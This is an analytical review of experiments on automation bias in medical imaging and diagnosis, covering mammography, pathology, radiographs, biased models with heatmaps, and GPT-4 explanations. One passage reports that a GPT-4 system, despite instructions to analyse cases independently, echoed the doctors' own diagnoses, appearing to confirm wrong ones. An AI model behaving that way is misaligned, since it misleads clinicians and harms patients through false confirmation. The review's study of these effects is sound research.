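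Sánchez credits the experiment with strong internal validity because it compares each radiologist with themselves. This removes differences between people, but the radiologists saw right and wrong suggestions on different mammograms, and one set could have been harder to read. That is probably a smaller problem than with a real model, because the researchers chose which mammograms got wrong suggestions. The sets could still differ by chance, since one contains only 12 mammograms.

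The missing baseline matters most for the comparison between groups. If a wrong suggestion made every radiologist abandon 40% of the answers they would have got right, very experienced radiologists who score 76% unaided would fall to about 45.5%, and inexperienced ones who score 33% would fall to 19.8%. These match the observed results, although both groups in this example defer equally often. H would be larger for the experts, at 30 points compared with 13. The unaided scores are invented, and the difference between them is probably too large, but some of the experts' apparent protection must come from being better at reading mammograms.

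The groups also seem to have differed in how readily they deferred. Dratsch and colleagues scored how strongly the wrong suggestions biased the radiologists' ratings. When the suggested category was too high, the mean bias score was 4.0 for the inexperienced group, 2.4 for the moderately experienced group and 1.2 for the very experienced group. Following a suggestion that is too high can lead to an unnecessary biopsy, while following one that is too low can mean missing a cancer. The inexperienced radiologists also gave the AI a median of nine out of ten for accuracy and their own ratings two.

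Their deference was not obviously unreasonable, because the AI was right on 28 of the 40 test mammograms and a radiologist who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. Applying the percentages in the table to those 40 mammograms gives overall scores of about 62% for the inexperienced group, 64% for the moderately experienced and 71% for the very experienced. The inexperienced radiologists each rejected between five and six right suggestions, on average, and corrected only two or three wrong ones, so they would have scored higher by always agreeing with the AI.

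The ten opening cases gave the radiologists further reason to agree with the suggestions. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a rate from a few results, gives an estimated accuracy of 11/12, or 92%, for a system that has been right ten times out of ten. A radiologist who recognised all ten suggestions as correct would therefore have expected a far lower error rate than the 30% that followed. Since every participant saw the ten cases, the experiment cannot show how much those cases added to the radiologists' trust.

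Sánchez points out that an error rate of 30% is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. Radiologists who noticed several errors may have become more sceptical. If so, a system that seldom fails could be more likely to mislead radiologists when it does fail.

The scoring also counts some mistakes that would make little difference to a patient. A radiologist who chooses category 4 instead of 5 is scored as wrong, even though both categories lead to a biopsy. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, avoids this problem by grouping categories 1 and 2 together and 4 and 5 together, and counting any answer in the correct group as accurate.

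### Experience and false flags

A later experiment used smaller errors and more experienced readers. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) describes how Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They first read them unaided, then with an AI's suggested categories, and finally with both the categories and heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the model. The researchers had moved 30% of the categories by one step without telling the radiologists.

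When the radiologists saw the altered category before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). The rate was similar (33.9%) when they saw the category after a first reading. The rate fell by about half in the session with heatmaps, but the radiologists had already read the same mammograms twice by then, so familiarity may explain part of the drop.

The two least experienced radiologists followed 41.7% of the altered categories that they saw first, and the two most experienced followed 30.0%. Each pair made 60 readings, so the difference is seven readings. The rates also include any cases where a radiologist would have chosen the same wrong category without the suggestion. The experiment therefore supports the view that experts follow wrong suggestions too, but it provides little evidence of how much experience helps.

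Brain scans provide clearer evidence on experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 scans, with and without an AI's marks. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and seven of 30 with them. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

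Unlike the mammogram experiment, this comparison has an unaided baseline. The three groups did almost equally well on it, so the difference between them lies in how they responded to the marks. H was 40 points for the inexperienced readers, 13 for the moderately experienced and zero for the very experienced. The groups were very small, and zero in 30 readings does not mean that experts are immune. But experience could plausibly help, because a false mark points to a particular spot that the reader can check. One false mark was on an infundibulum, a harmless widening where a branch leaves an artery, and a reader who has seen many of these can recognize it and dismiss the mark.

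### Cancers that the software leaves unmarked

Experience may help less when the software misses something, because there is no mark to examine. Long before the current generation of AI, researchers raised this concern about computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks possible signs of cancer on a mammogram so that the person reading it does not overlook them.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, gave 20 film readers 60 sets of mammograms together with CAD output. Thirty of the sets contained cancer, and the researchers deliberately chose cases so that the software had failed on half of these cancers, an unusually large share. Because the results were unexpected, they then asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the output. The readers with CAD had significantly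 lower sensitivity (the share of cancers recalled for further tests), and the difference was greatest for cancers the software had not marked correctly.

The second group read without predictions, so the difference between the groups on the cancers that CAD processed wrongly estimates H for omission errors. But the groups consisted of different people, and the researchers added the second only after seeing the first group's results. If the second group were simply better readers, they would also have had their biggest advantage on difficult cancers, which may be the ones CAD tends to miss.

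Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, avoided this problem by testing the same people twice. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided. Six weeks later they read the same cases again with a commercial AI system, which marked suspicious regions and gave each a score out of 100. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked regions in 14 of the 20 cases without cancer.

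On the cancers that the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points, from 71% to 39%, or from ten of the 14 cancers to between five and six. These readers had far more experience than most of the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment.

False AI marks appeared to make readers more accurate. On the 14 cancer-free cases that the AI had marked, median specificity, the share of women whom readers correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39% when readers saw the marks. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, takes this as a sign that radiologists' scepticism towards AI marks is reasonably well judged. But scepticism can only explain why readers would ignore false marks, not why they would do better with them than without them.

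AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) shows a normal mammogram on which the software marked three regions, scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. The software displayed any region that scored at least 10. Six of the ten readers had marked a false-positive region on this mammogram unaided, but only two did with the AI. The scores may explain the drop. The study counts the software's marks as false alarms, but a reader could take a score of 35 as reassurance. If readers did, they followed the AI on cases like this too.

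Another possibility is that the AI made readers less willing to recall anyone. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a study in which half of the cases were cancers, AI information lowered radiologists' sensitivity from 81% to 75% and raised their specificity from 67% to 86%. Without AI, the radiologists had recalled women much more readily than the original screeners of the same mammograms, because they knew or sensed that cancer was common in the test. The AI's output suited ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and brought their decisions closer to normal practice.

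Two-thirds of the cases in Taib and colleagues' test were cancers, so the same thing may have happened there. Readers in ordinary screening are already reluctant to recall women and would probably find fewer than 71% of such cancers unaided. That would leave less room for the AI to lower their detection rate, so H would be smaller in practice.

The eye-tracking results do little to explain why readers missed cancers with the AI. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. Hall quotes the researchers' view that reduced search left the lesions undetected. But over 25 seconds, the median reading time for a case with no marks, the difference is less than one fixation. That seems too small to explain the loss of almost half of the cancers that readers had found. Some readers may have looked at the tumour and decided it was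 harmless because the AI had not marked it.

### Results from live screening

AI can still improve mammogram reading on balance. The 150 cases in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* were half cancers and half healthy women, and readers distinguished the two better, on average, with AI support than without it. The most important evidence comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Sánchez summarises its results:

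| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are diagnosed between screening rounds and include cancers that readers missed. If AI support had caused readers to miss many more cancers than it helped them find, the interval cancer rate should have risen. The rate did not rise, although the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. AI support also reduced the reading workload by 44%.

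These totals measure the net effect of AI support, so the AI could still do considerable harm on the cancers it misses. For example, if an AI system misses one cancer in ten, and its failure to flag those cancers lowers readers' sensitivity on them by 32 points, as in Taib and colleagues' test, overall sensitivity falls by 3.2 points. If the system also raises sensitivity by 11 points on the nine cancers in ten that it flags, the net result is a 6.7-point rise in overall sensitivity, the same as in MASAI. In *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues describe this trade-off as a potential gain for some patients and harm for others. MASAI's standard arm used two human readers, so its comparison does not measure how AI support changes one radiologist's performance.

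Trust also develops differently in live screening. The MASAI figures imply about eight cancers per 1,000 women, so a system that misses one cancer in ten would miss one for every 1,250 women screened. A radiologist would see many hundreds of unmarked mammograms that were normal before seeing one that was not. Dratsch and colleagues built trust with a run of only ten correct outputs. The much longer run in live screening could make omission errors more likely than in a test where the AI fails repeatedly. Taib and colleagues' readers had little experience of working with AI, so their results do not show the effect of such a run.

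In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers who are used to a good system may overlook a change in its performance after a software update. She recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases representative of its own population. This would show how often the AI misses cancers. To find out how many of those cancers its radiologists also miss, the institution would need them to read the cases with and without the AI.

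## Tumour slides and radiographs: experts who answer before they see the AI

Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists never rated a mammogram without a suggestion, so it is unclear which of their mistakes the suggestions caused. A before-and-after experiment, in which the expert commits to an answer, sees the model's answer and may then revise, gives a better indication. A change from right to wrong is a harmful switch, and the reverse is a helpful switch. Counting the two separately is useful because a group that makes ten of each ends up with the same accuracy as a group that ignores the model.

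### Estimating the share of tumour cells

Before a laboratory tests a tumour's DNA, a pathologist estimates what percentage of the cells in the sample are tumour cells. Direct DNA sequencing needs at least 25%. If the sample has less than that but the pathologist's estimate is too high, the test can miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Pathologists usually estimate by eye because counting takes too long, and their estimates often differ widely.

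Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 people estimate this percentage on 20 images of tissue. The participants were 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one non-physician member of a pathology team. Fifteen of the 28 had more than 15 years' experience. They first worked unaided, then two weeks later estimated the same images again with an AI's percentage and a display of the cells it had detected. They made a fresh estimate the second time, whereas people in the usual before-and-after design revise an answer they have just given.

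The wrong advice came from a real model's mistakes, which are more realistic than errors that researchers plant. The researchers trained the model on one collection of breast cancer images, then applied it to images from that collection and two others. It detected cells very accurately on about half of the study images and made substantial errors on the rest.

Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. In 67 of the 560 AI-supported assessments, the expert's second estimate moved across 25% to the same side as the AI's. Of these switches, 29 were helpful and 38 were harmful, so harmful switches occurred in about 7% of AI-supported assessments.

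Although harmful switches outnumbered helpful ones, the AI made the estimates more accurate on average. The mean distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 when participants had no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had one. Both results can hold because an estimate counts as a switch only if it crosses the threshold. If the true figure is 40%, an expert who moves from 60% to 45% gets 15 points closer without crossing it. An expert who moves from 24% to 27% when the true figure is 22% gets only three points worse but ends up on the wrong side.

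Some of the 38 harmful switches may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who says 24% one day could easily say 27% two weeks later, and if the AI's figure was also above 25%, the change would count as a harmful switch. The experiment had no group that made both estimates without the AI, so it didn't measure how often experts cross the 25% threshold by chance.

### Why the rate looks small

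A harmful switch can happen only when the expert is right and the model is wrong. The 560 assessments also include those where the model was right and those where the expert was already wrong. Let q be the share of all assessments in which the unaided expert is right and the model is wrong, and let s be the share of those in which the expert switches. The published rate is

q × s.

A rate of 7% could reflect very different behaviour by experts. They might have had the chance to make a harmful switch in 10% of assessments and switched in 70% of those, or had the chance in 35% and switched in 20% of those.

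Rosbach and colleagues do not report q, but their description of the model gives a rough limit. Suppose the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold for ten of the 20 images, and every expert was right unaided on those ten. Experts would then have had 280 opportunities for a harmful switch and switched in 14% of them, twice the published rate. The true figure is probably higher. If the AI was on the wrong side for five images and experts were right unaided on 70% of those, there would have been 98 opportunities and the rate would be 39%.

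Dividing by all assessments usefully shows how often wrong advice spoils a result in a laboratory whose model is wrong this often. That rate doesn't carry over to a laboratory with a better model, where harmful switches could be rarer even if pathologists deferred more. Studies with quite different values of q and s can also produce the same rate, so it means little that 7% falls within the 6 to 11% range an earlier review found in other medical specialties. Rosbach and colleagues take this match as a sign that automation bias is fairly robust across settings.

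### Time pressure

Participants assessed half of the images in each round under a ten-second countdown. Harmful switches were equally frequent with and without the countdown, at 19 out of 280 in each condition, but they were more severe with it. The estimates in these cases missed the true value by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it.

The evidence on severity is weak. The errors varied widely and each condition had only 19 switches, so the 8.4-point difference has a standard error of about six points and could easily be due to chance. Rosbach and colleagues report these figures descriptively, without testing them for significance. They also point out that pathologists usually feel time pressure from the number of cases waiting rather than from a countdown on each one.

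Their explanation for the greater severity is that people rely more on the AI when they are short of time. To measure reliance, they compared how far the expert's estimate had moved with how far it remained from the AI's. If I is the first estimate, A is the AI's and F is the final one, reliance is

|F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|).

An expert who moves from 20% to 30% when the AI gives 40% has moved halfway towards the AI's figure, so their reliance score is 0.5. Across all assessments, average reliance rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference.

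This measure ignores direction, so an expert who goes from 30% to 20% when the AI gives 50% still scores 0.25 despite moving away from the AI. If people are less consistent when they hurry, some of the rise could come from inconsistency rather than reliance.

### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first information one receives. Rosbach and colleagues tested for it separately, with a regression that predicted each expert's final estimate from their own first estimate and the AI's. The expert's own estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's 0.44. Among experts with the same first estimate, a ten-point increase in the AI's estimate was associated with a 4.4-point increase in the final one. Under time pressure the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48.

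If two equally accurate sources make independent errors, the best estimate is their average, so a weight near one half is not in itself a bias. People who receive advice typically move only about 30% of the way towards it. Whether experts gave less weight to bad advice matters more, and they apparently did. The AI's weight was 0.74 when its estimate was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away.

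The experts seem to be good at telling good advice from bad, but the two-week gap makes it hard to be sure. Suppose the true figure is 40%, the expert first says 20% and the AI says 42%. Two weeks later the expert looks again, ignores the AI and says 35%. The expert has only corrected an unusually poor first estimate, but seems to have moved 68% of the way towards the AI. Cases in which the AI beat the first estimate will include many poor first estimates, so the weight of 0.74 is probably too high. The overall weight of 0.44 may be too high for the same reason.

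More experienced participants relied on the AI less, as in the mammography experiment. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of experience, or by 0.18 from the bottom (less than five years) to the top (more than 15). Only two participants had less than five years of experience. This measure also counts reliance on correct advice, so experts who rely on the AI less could lose some of its benefit as well as avoid some of its harm.

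### Heatmaps and diagnoses on radiographs

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones looked for fractures and other abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand. For each image, they gave an answer, saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the model, and answered again. After going through all the images in an examination, they saw the model's prediction (abnormality or no abnormality) with its percentage confidence, and gave a final answer.

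The model had performed well on its original test images but did poorly on these, which came from an Australian hospital. It was right on 12 of the 21 examinations. Each participant received three examinations at random.

| | Before the AI | After heatmap and verdict | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | | | |
| All participants | 49.2% | 62.6% | +13.4 points |
| Students | 44.3% | 57.3% | +13.0 points |
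| Qualified radiographers | 50.5% | 65.2% | +14.7 points |
| **Model wrong** | | | |
| All participants | 62.3% | 57.5% | −4.8 points |
| Students | 59.0% | 49.4% | −9.6 points |
| Qualified radiographers | 68.6% | 64.3% | −4.3 points |

These are net changes in each group's accuracy. A drop of 4.8 points could mean that about 5% of answers switched from right to wrong, or that about 15% did and 10% switched from wrong to right.

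The figures also compare "before" answers about single images with final answers about whole examinations, which contained about three images on average. A fracture may show clearly in one view and hardly at all in another, so participants probably became more accurate simply by seeing all the views. Rainey and colleagues asked for an answer on the whole examination just before they revealed the verdict. These answers would have been a better baseline, but they left them out of the analysis.

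If seeing every view added four points, for example, the gain from a correct model would shrink from 13.4 points to 9.4, and the harm from a wrong one would grow from 4.8 to 8.8. The published figures therefore probably overstate the AI's benefit and understate its harm.

The difference between students and qualified radiographers is also uncertain. The published percentages are averages across examinations, and the model was wrong on only nine. If every answer counts equally, the published totals imply a drop of 6.4 points for students and 4.1 for radiographers, a much smaller difference. Rainey and colleagues reported a significant improvement where the model was right but no significant change where it was wrong. There is better evidence that students were more easily swayed in general. They said the model's verdict changed their minds 32.7% of the time, compared with 19.3% for qualified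 radiographers.

The heatmap alone did not improve accuracy. When the model was right, accuracy stayed at 49.2% after participants saw the heatmap. On examinations with an abnormality, accuracy fell significantly, from 65.9% to 57.6%, then rose to 72.4% once participants saw the model's prediction. A heatmap shows which areas influenced the prediction but not the prediction itself, and participants may have misread the highlighted areas.

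Rainey and colleagues collected their data during the pandemic, so participants used their own devices. Forty viewed the X-rays on a phone and only three on a diagnostic workstation. Accuracy without the AI was 52%, hardly better than guessing, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often radiographers make mistakes at work.

### Does answering first protect?

Answering before seeing the AI's prediction may reduce automation bias, because experts must examine the case without help and then have their own judgment to compare with the model's. But people are reluctant to reverse a decision, so they may also keep a wrong answer when the model is right.

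*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which both effects seem to have occurred. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI's output from the start, and others saw it only after giving a provisional answer. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their answers. They took about as long as the others but found the AI less useful. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, yet seeing its output from the start improved their performance only marginally because they also accepted more of its mistakes.

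Answering first therefore seems to reduce switching towards both right and wrong predictions. If it reduced both in the same proportion, the break-even accuracy would not change, and answering first would prevent errors overall only if the model's accuracy was below that level. With a more accurate model, it would still protect patients whose predictions were wrong, but it would leave more errors uncorrected among the other patients than it prevented.

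It is also unclear how much answering first protects experts. Pesapane's breast radiologists followed altered categories almost as often after making a first reading as when they saw the categories before deciding. Fogliato and colleagues summarise studies with lay participants, which had mixed results. One found that people relied less on wrong advice if they answered first, while another found no anchoring effect and no difference in performance.

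Doctors can act on an AI's output after committing to a different answer. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, showed 231 emergency physicians chest X-rays, some of which showed a collapsed lung. In 339 readings, physicians called a subtle case normal. After seeing the AI's mark, they chose to order a CT scan in 211 of these (62%). Every AI output in the study was correct, so the study could not show physicians switching from a right answer to a wrong one because of the AI. Ordering a CT scan is also a cautious response that does not require accepting the AI's diagnosis.

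*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of whether it matters if doctors consult the AI before or after forming their own view. The trial randomly assigned 70 doctors, almost all in internal medicine, to use a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after assessing written patient cases themselves. The system gave its own analysis and could then compare it with the doctor's and comment on where they differed. Graders scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

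Doctors who saw the AI first scored 85%. Those who first answered using conventional resources, such as medical reference sites, scored 75% before seeing the AI and 82% after. The three-point difference between the final scores was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of answering first to 7.6 points in favour of seeing the AI first. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

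The trial does not report separate results for cases in which the AI's advice was wrong, so it cannot show whether answering first protected doctors from wrong advice. The AI scored 87% on its own, and when advice is mostly good, a group that resists it will tend to score lower even if it avoids more of the AI's mistakes. The closest figure to a count of harmful switches is for the doctors who answered first. After they saw the AI's advice, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Everett and colleagues report the falls as 8% of cases, but that total, like the one behind the pathologists' 7%, includes cases where the advice was good. They also do not say whether the AI's advice was wrong in those 12 cases.

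Answering first caused another problem in the trial. Doctors in that group pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and these influenced the AI even though it had been instructed to analyse the case independently first. In a sample of 29 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had not seen a doctor's answers. The AI could therefore appear to confirm a doctor's wrong diagnosis by repeating it. To prevent this, a hospital could record the doctor's answer but withhold it from the model until the model has produced its own.

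## Acute respiratory failure: a biased model and explanations that did not help

A hospital can also try to protect clinicians from a model's mistakes by showing them the basis of each prediction. A doctor who sees that a model diagnosed pneumonia from the patient's bones has good reason to ignore the diagnosis. In *Combining chest X-rays and electronic health record (EHR) data using machine learning* (2021), researchers at the University of Michigan reported that their model had diagnosed heart failure partly from the presence of a pacemaker. They suggested that clinicians might recognise such a shortcut and discount the prediction.

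*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. In an online survey, the clinicians read nine vignettes (written patient cases) about people in hospital with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly cannot take in enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged separately how likely each of three conditions was to have caused the failure: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting obstruction of the airways).

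According to The Hospitalist, the first two vignettes had no AI input and provided the baseline. The next six included a model's predictions, and the last included a consultation from a hypothetical colleague, for comparison with human advice.

### How the researchers biased the models

A systematically biased model makes inaccurate predictions for a whole group of patients. Models can pick up such biases from their training data. *Deep Learning for Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-ray Images*, a survey of the field, gives the example of a hospital that uses one X-ray machine mainly for lower-risk patients. A model trained on that hospital's images could learn to recognise the machine instead of the disease.

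Jabbour and colleagues built the bias in on purpose. Three of the six AI vignettes used a standard, reasonably accurate model, and three used a biased one. The trial's registration, University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, lists three rules, of which each clinician encountered one:

- Heart failure: the model always gave a high likelihood if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more.
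- Pneumonia: it always gave a high likelihood if the patient was 80 or older.
- COPD: it always gave a high likelihood if the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray.

The predictions for the other two diagnoses came from the standard model. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heatmap with every prediction and 231 to see the predictions alone.

### The effect on accuracy

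Without AI, clinicians were right in 73.0% of their assessments. The table shows their accuracy with AI and the change from that baseline, including the 95% confidence interval for the change.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9%, up 2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | 77.4%, up 4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7%, down 11.3 points (7.2 to 15.5) | 63.9%, down 9.1 points (4.9 to 13.2) |

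Adding heatmaps to the biased model's predictions recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the trial does not rule out a useful benefit. Heatmaps also added 1.5 points with the standard model. If clinicians had used the heatmaps to tell good predictions from bad ones, they should have helped far more with the biased model.

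The clinicians always saw the baseline vignettes first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison. Tiredness probably does not explain the drop, because accuracy rose on the standard-model vignettes, which also came after the baseline.

The 11.3 points somewhat understate H, the wrong-prediction harm, because the average includes patients for whom the biased model was right. A model that predicts pneumonia for everyone over 80, for example, is right about those who have it. The Hospitalist reports that the loss was mainly in specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed conditions that patients did not have. One would expect this error from clinicians who follow a model that diagnoses too much.

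The harm could be larger for another reason. The Hospitalist describes accuracy as correct diagnoses divided by all assessments, and on a biased vignette only one of the three predictions was biased. If the 11.3 points average over all three, and the two standard predictions raised accuracy by 2.9 points as they did elsewhere, accuracy on the biased diagnosis must have fallen by

3 × 11.3 + 2 × 2.9 = 39.7 points.

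If the figure covers only the biased diagnosis, the fall was 11.3 points. The published number is therefore consistent with either a moderate effect or a very large one.

A hospital's overall accuracy could hide this harm. If every biased vignette showed a patient who triggered the rule, the 2.9-point gain and the 11.3-point loss would cancel out at a hospital where about 20% of patients triggered it.

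### Why the heatmaps did not expose the error

Grad-CAM, a common method for making heatmaps, starts from a stack of coarse grids inside the model, A₁, A₂ and so on. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM then gives grid k a weight αₖ, which measures how much the score for the diagnosis would rise if the values in that grid rose. The heatmap is the weighted sum, with negative values set to zero:

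max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …).

Software stretches the result over the X-ray and colours it. The heatmap shows where the influential patterns were, but not what they were or why they counted towards the diagnosis. If the heatmap highlights a lung, the model could be responding to infection, fluid or something irrelevant in the same place.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows two example heatmaps for pneumonia. In the standard model's heatmap, the colour lies over the lung. In the biased model's heatmap, it lies over the collarbones, ribs and spine, because the researchers had trained that model to predict age. They presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it. Michael Sjoding, one of the researchers, told Axios in *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023)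 that the biased heart failure model's heatmap highlighted body fat. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly.

To discount the prediction, a clinician has to know that the colours mark what influenced the model, not where the disease is. They must then realise that nobody can diagnose pneumonia from ribs, and conclude that the model has learned something else. This is much harder for someone who does not know that models can fail in this way. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, 66.7% of participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, and only 31.6% had used clinical decision support tools before. These figures make this account plausible, but they do not show that the clinicians who knew about bias did any better.

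The biases may also have seemed medically reasonable. Pneumonia is more common in old age and obesity raises the risk of heart failure, so a clinician who understood the heatmap might have thought the model was right to consider these factors. The model's mistake was to rate the disease as highly likely in every such patient, which one patient's heatmap cannot show. A heatmap is also poorly suited to revealing the filter, because it marks locations and the filter alters the whole image.

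A clinician who reads the heatmap correctly learns that the prediction is worthless but does not learn what is wrong with the patient. Even a perfect warning could therefore return accuracy only to about 73%.

Heatmaps have added little in other experiments, including Rainey and colleagues' study of radiographers. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap, but the gain from adding the heatmap was not significant. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, gave 28 clinicians AI advice on breast cancer with increasing amounts of explanation. They found that more explanation did not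 always improve the clinicians' trust or diagnoses.

Heatmaps may be more useful to the people who check a model before a hospital adopts it. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* recommends them for this because they can show that a model relies on background texture, which an overall accuracy score would not reveal. People checking a model can compare hundreds of heatmaps and are looking for faults, whereas Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians each saw three biased predictions while trying to diagnose a patient. Another option is to keep suspect predictions from clinicians altogether, as a later experiment on the same condition did with 259 clinicians (*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*).

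### Explanations in words

Written explanations do not require readers to interpret colours, but they may be convincing even when they are incorrect. The review *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* warns that clinicians may trust such explanations too much, which would worsen automation bias.

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) compared written explanations with heatmaps. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant viewed 80 X-rays and judged whether a finding suggested by the AI was present on each one. They saw 20 X-rays in each of four conditions: no explanation, a heatmap, a written explanation, or both. The AI was right on 70% of the images. The written explanations came from a model trained on sentences from real radiology reports, not from a general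 chatbot.

When the AI was wrong, participants with written explanations were 6.2 points less accurate than those with heatmaps and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. The experiment had no condition without AI, so the total harm from wrong predictions is unknown. But the harm with each kind of explanation is measured from the same unaided accuracy, so the difference in accuracy between two groups equals the difference in harm. Wrong predictions therefore lowered accuracy by about six points more with written explanations than with heatmaps.

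The closest test of whether a fluent explanation makes a wrong answer more persuasive uses three radiologists' ratings of how much correct information each explanation contained. When the AI's suggestion was wrong but its explanation scored relatively high, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. The explanations with the most errors were therefore not the most misleading. An accurate description of a shadow on the lung can make a wrong diagnosis more believable, whereas an obvious mistake may warn the reader.

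Text explanations also helped people accept correct advice. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with heatmaps. Across all images, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text and 63.8% on average in the other conditions, so text seems to have made them generally more willing to agree.

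Participants were poor judges of this effect. They preferred written explanations and thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the same model made both sets of predictions. They spent 42.8 seconds per image with text and 36.0 with no explanation, so they were not simply rushing to agree.

### Step-by-step reasoning and ranked lists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested explanations from a 2024 version of GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, on more experienced readers. The participants were 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years in medicine. Each typed a diagnosis for 20 published cases, each with a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The researchers randomly assigned them to work unaided or with one of three kinds of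 GPT-4 output: a short answer, a ranked list of five diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| GPT-4's output | Radiologists | GPT-4 right | Accuracy compared with unaided group | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 24 | 75% | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list (first item) | 30 | 65% | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
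| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges cover cases in which GPT-4's explanation was correct and cases in which it was not. Only the 12.2-point improvement was statistically significant.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists to identify errors. The comparison with the ranked list supports this, but radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with the short answer. The reasoning's advantage over the short answer seems to come from GPT-4 being right more often and from radiologists following it slightly more when it was right.

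The short answers, however, averaged 63 words and sometimes included a brief explanation. GPT-4 also produced each kind of output separately and made different mistakes in each, with five wrong diagnoses among the short answers, seven at the top of the lists and four with step-by-step reasoning. Any difference in how often radiologists followed the wrong diagnoses could therefore be due to how convincing those particular mistakes were.

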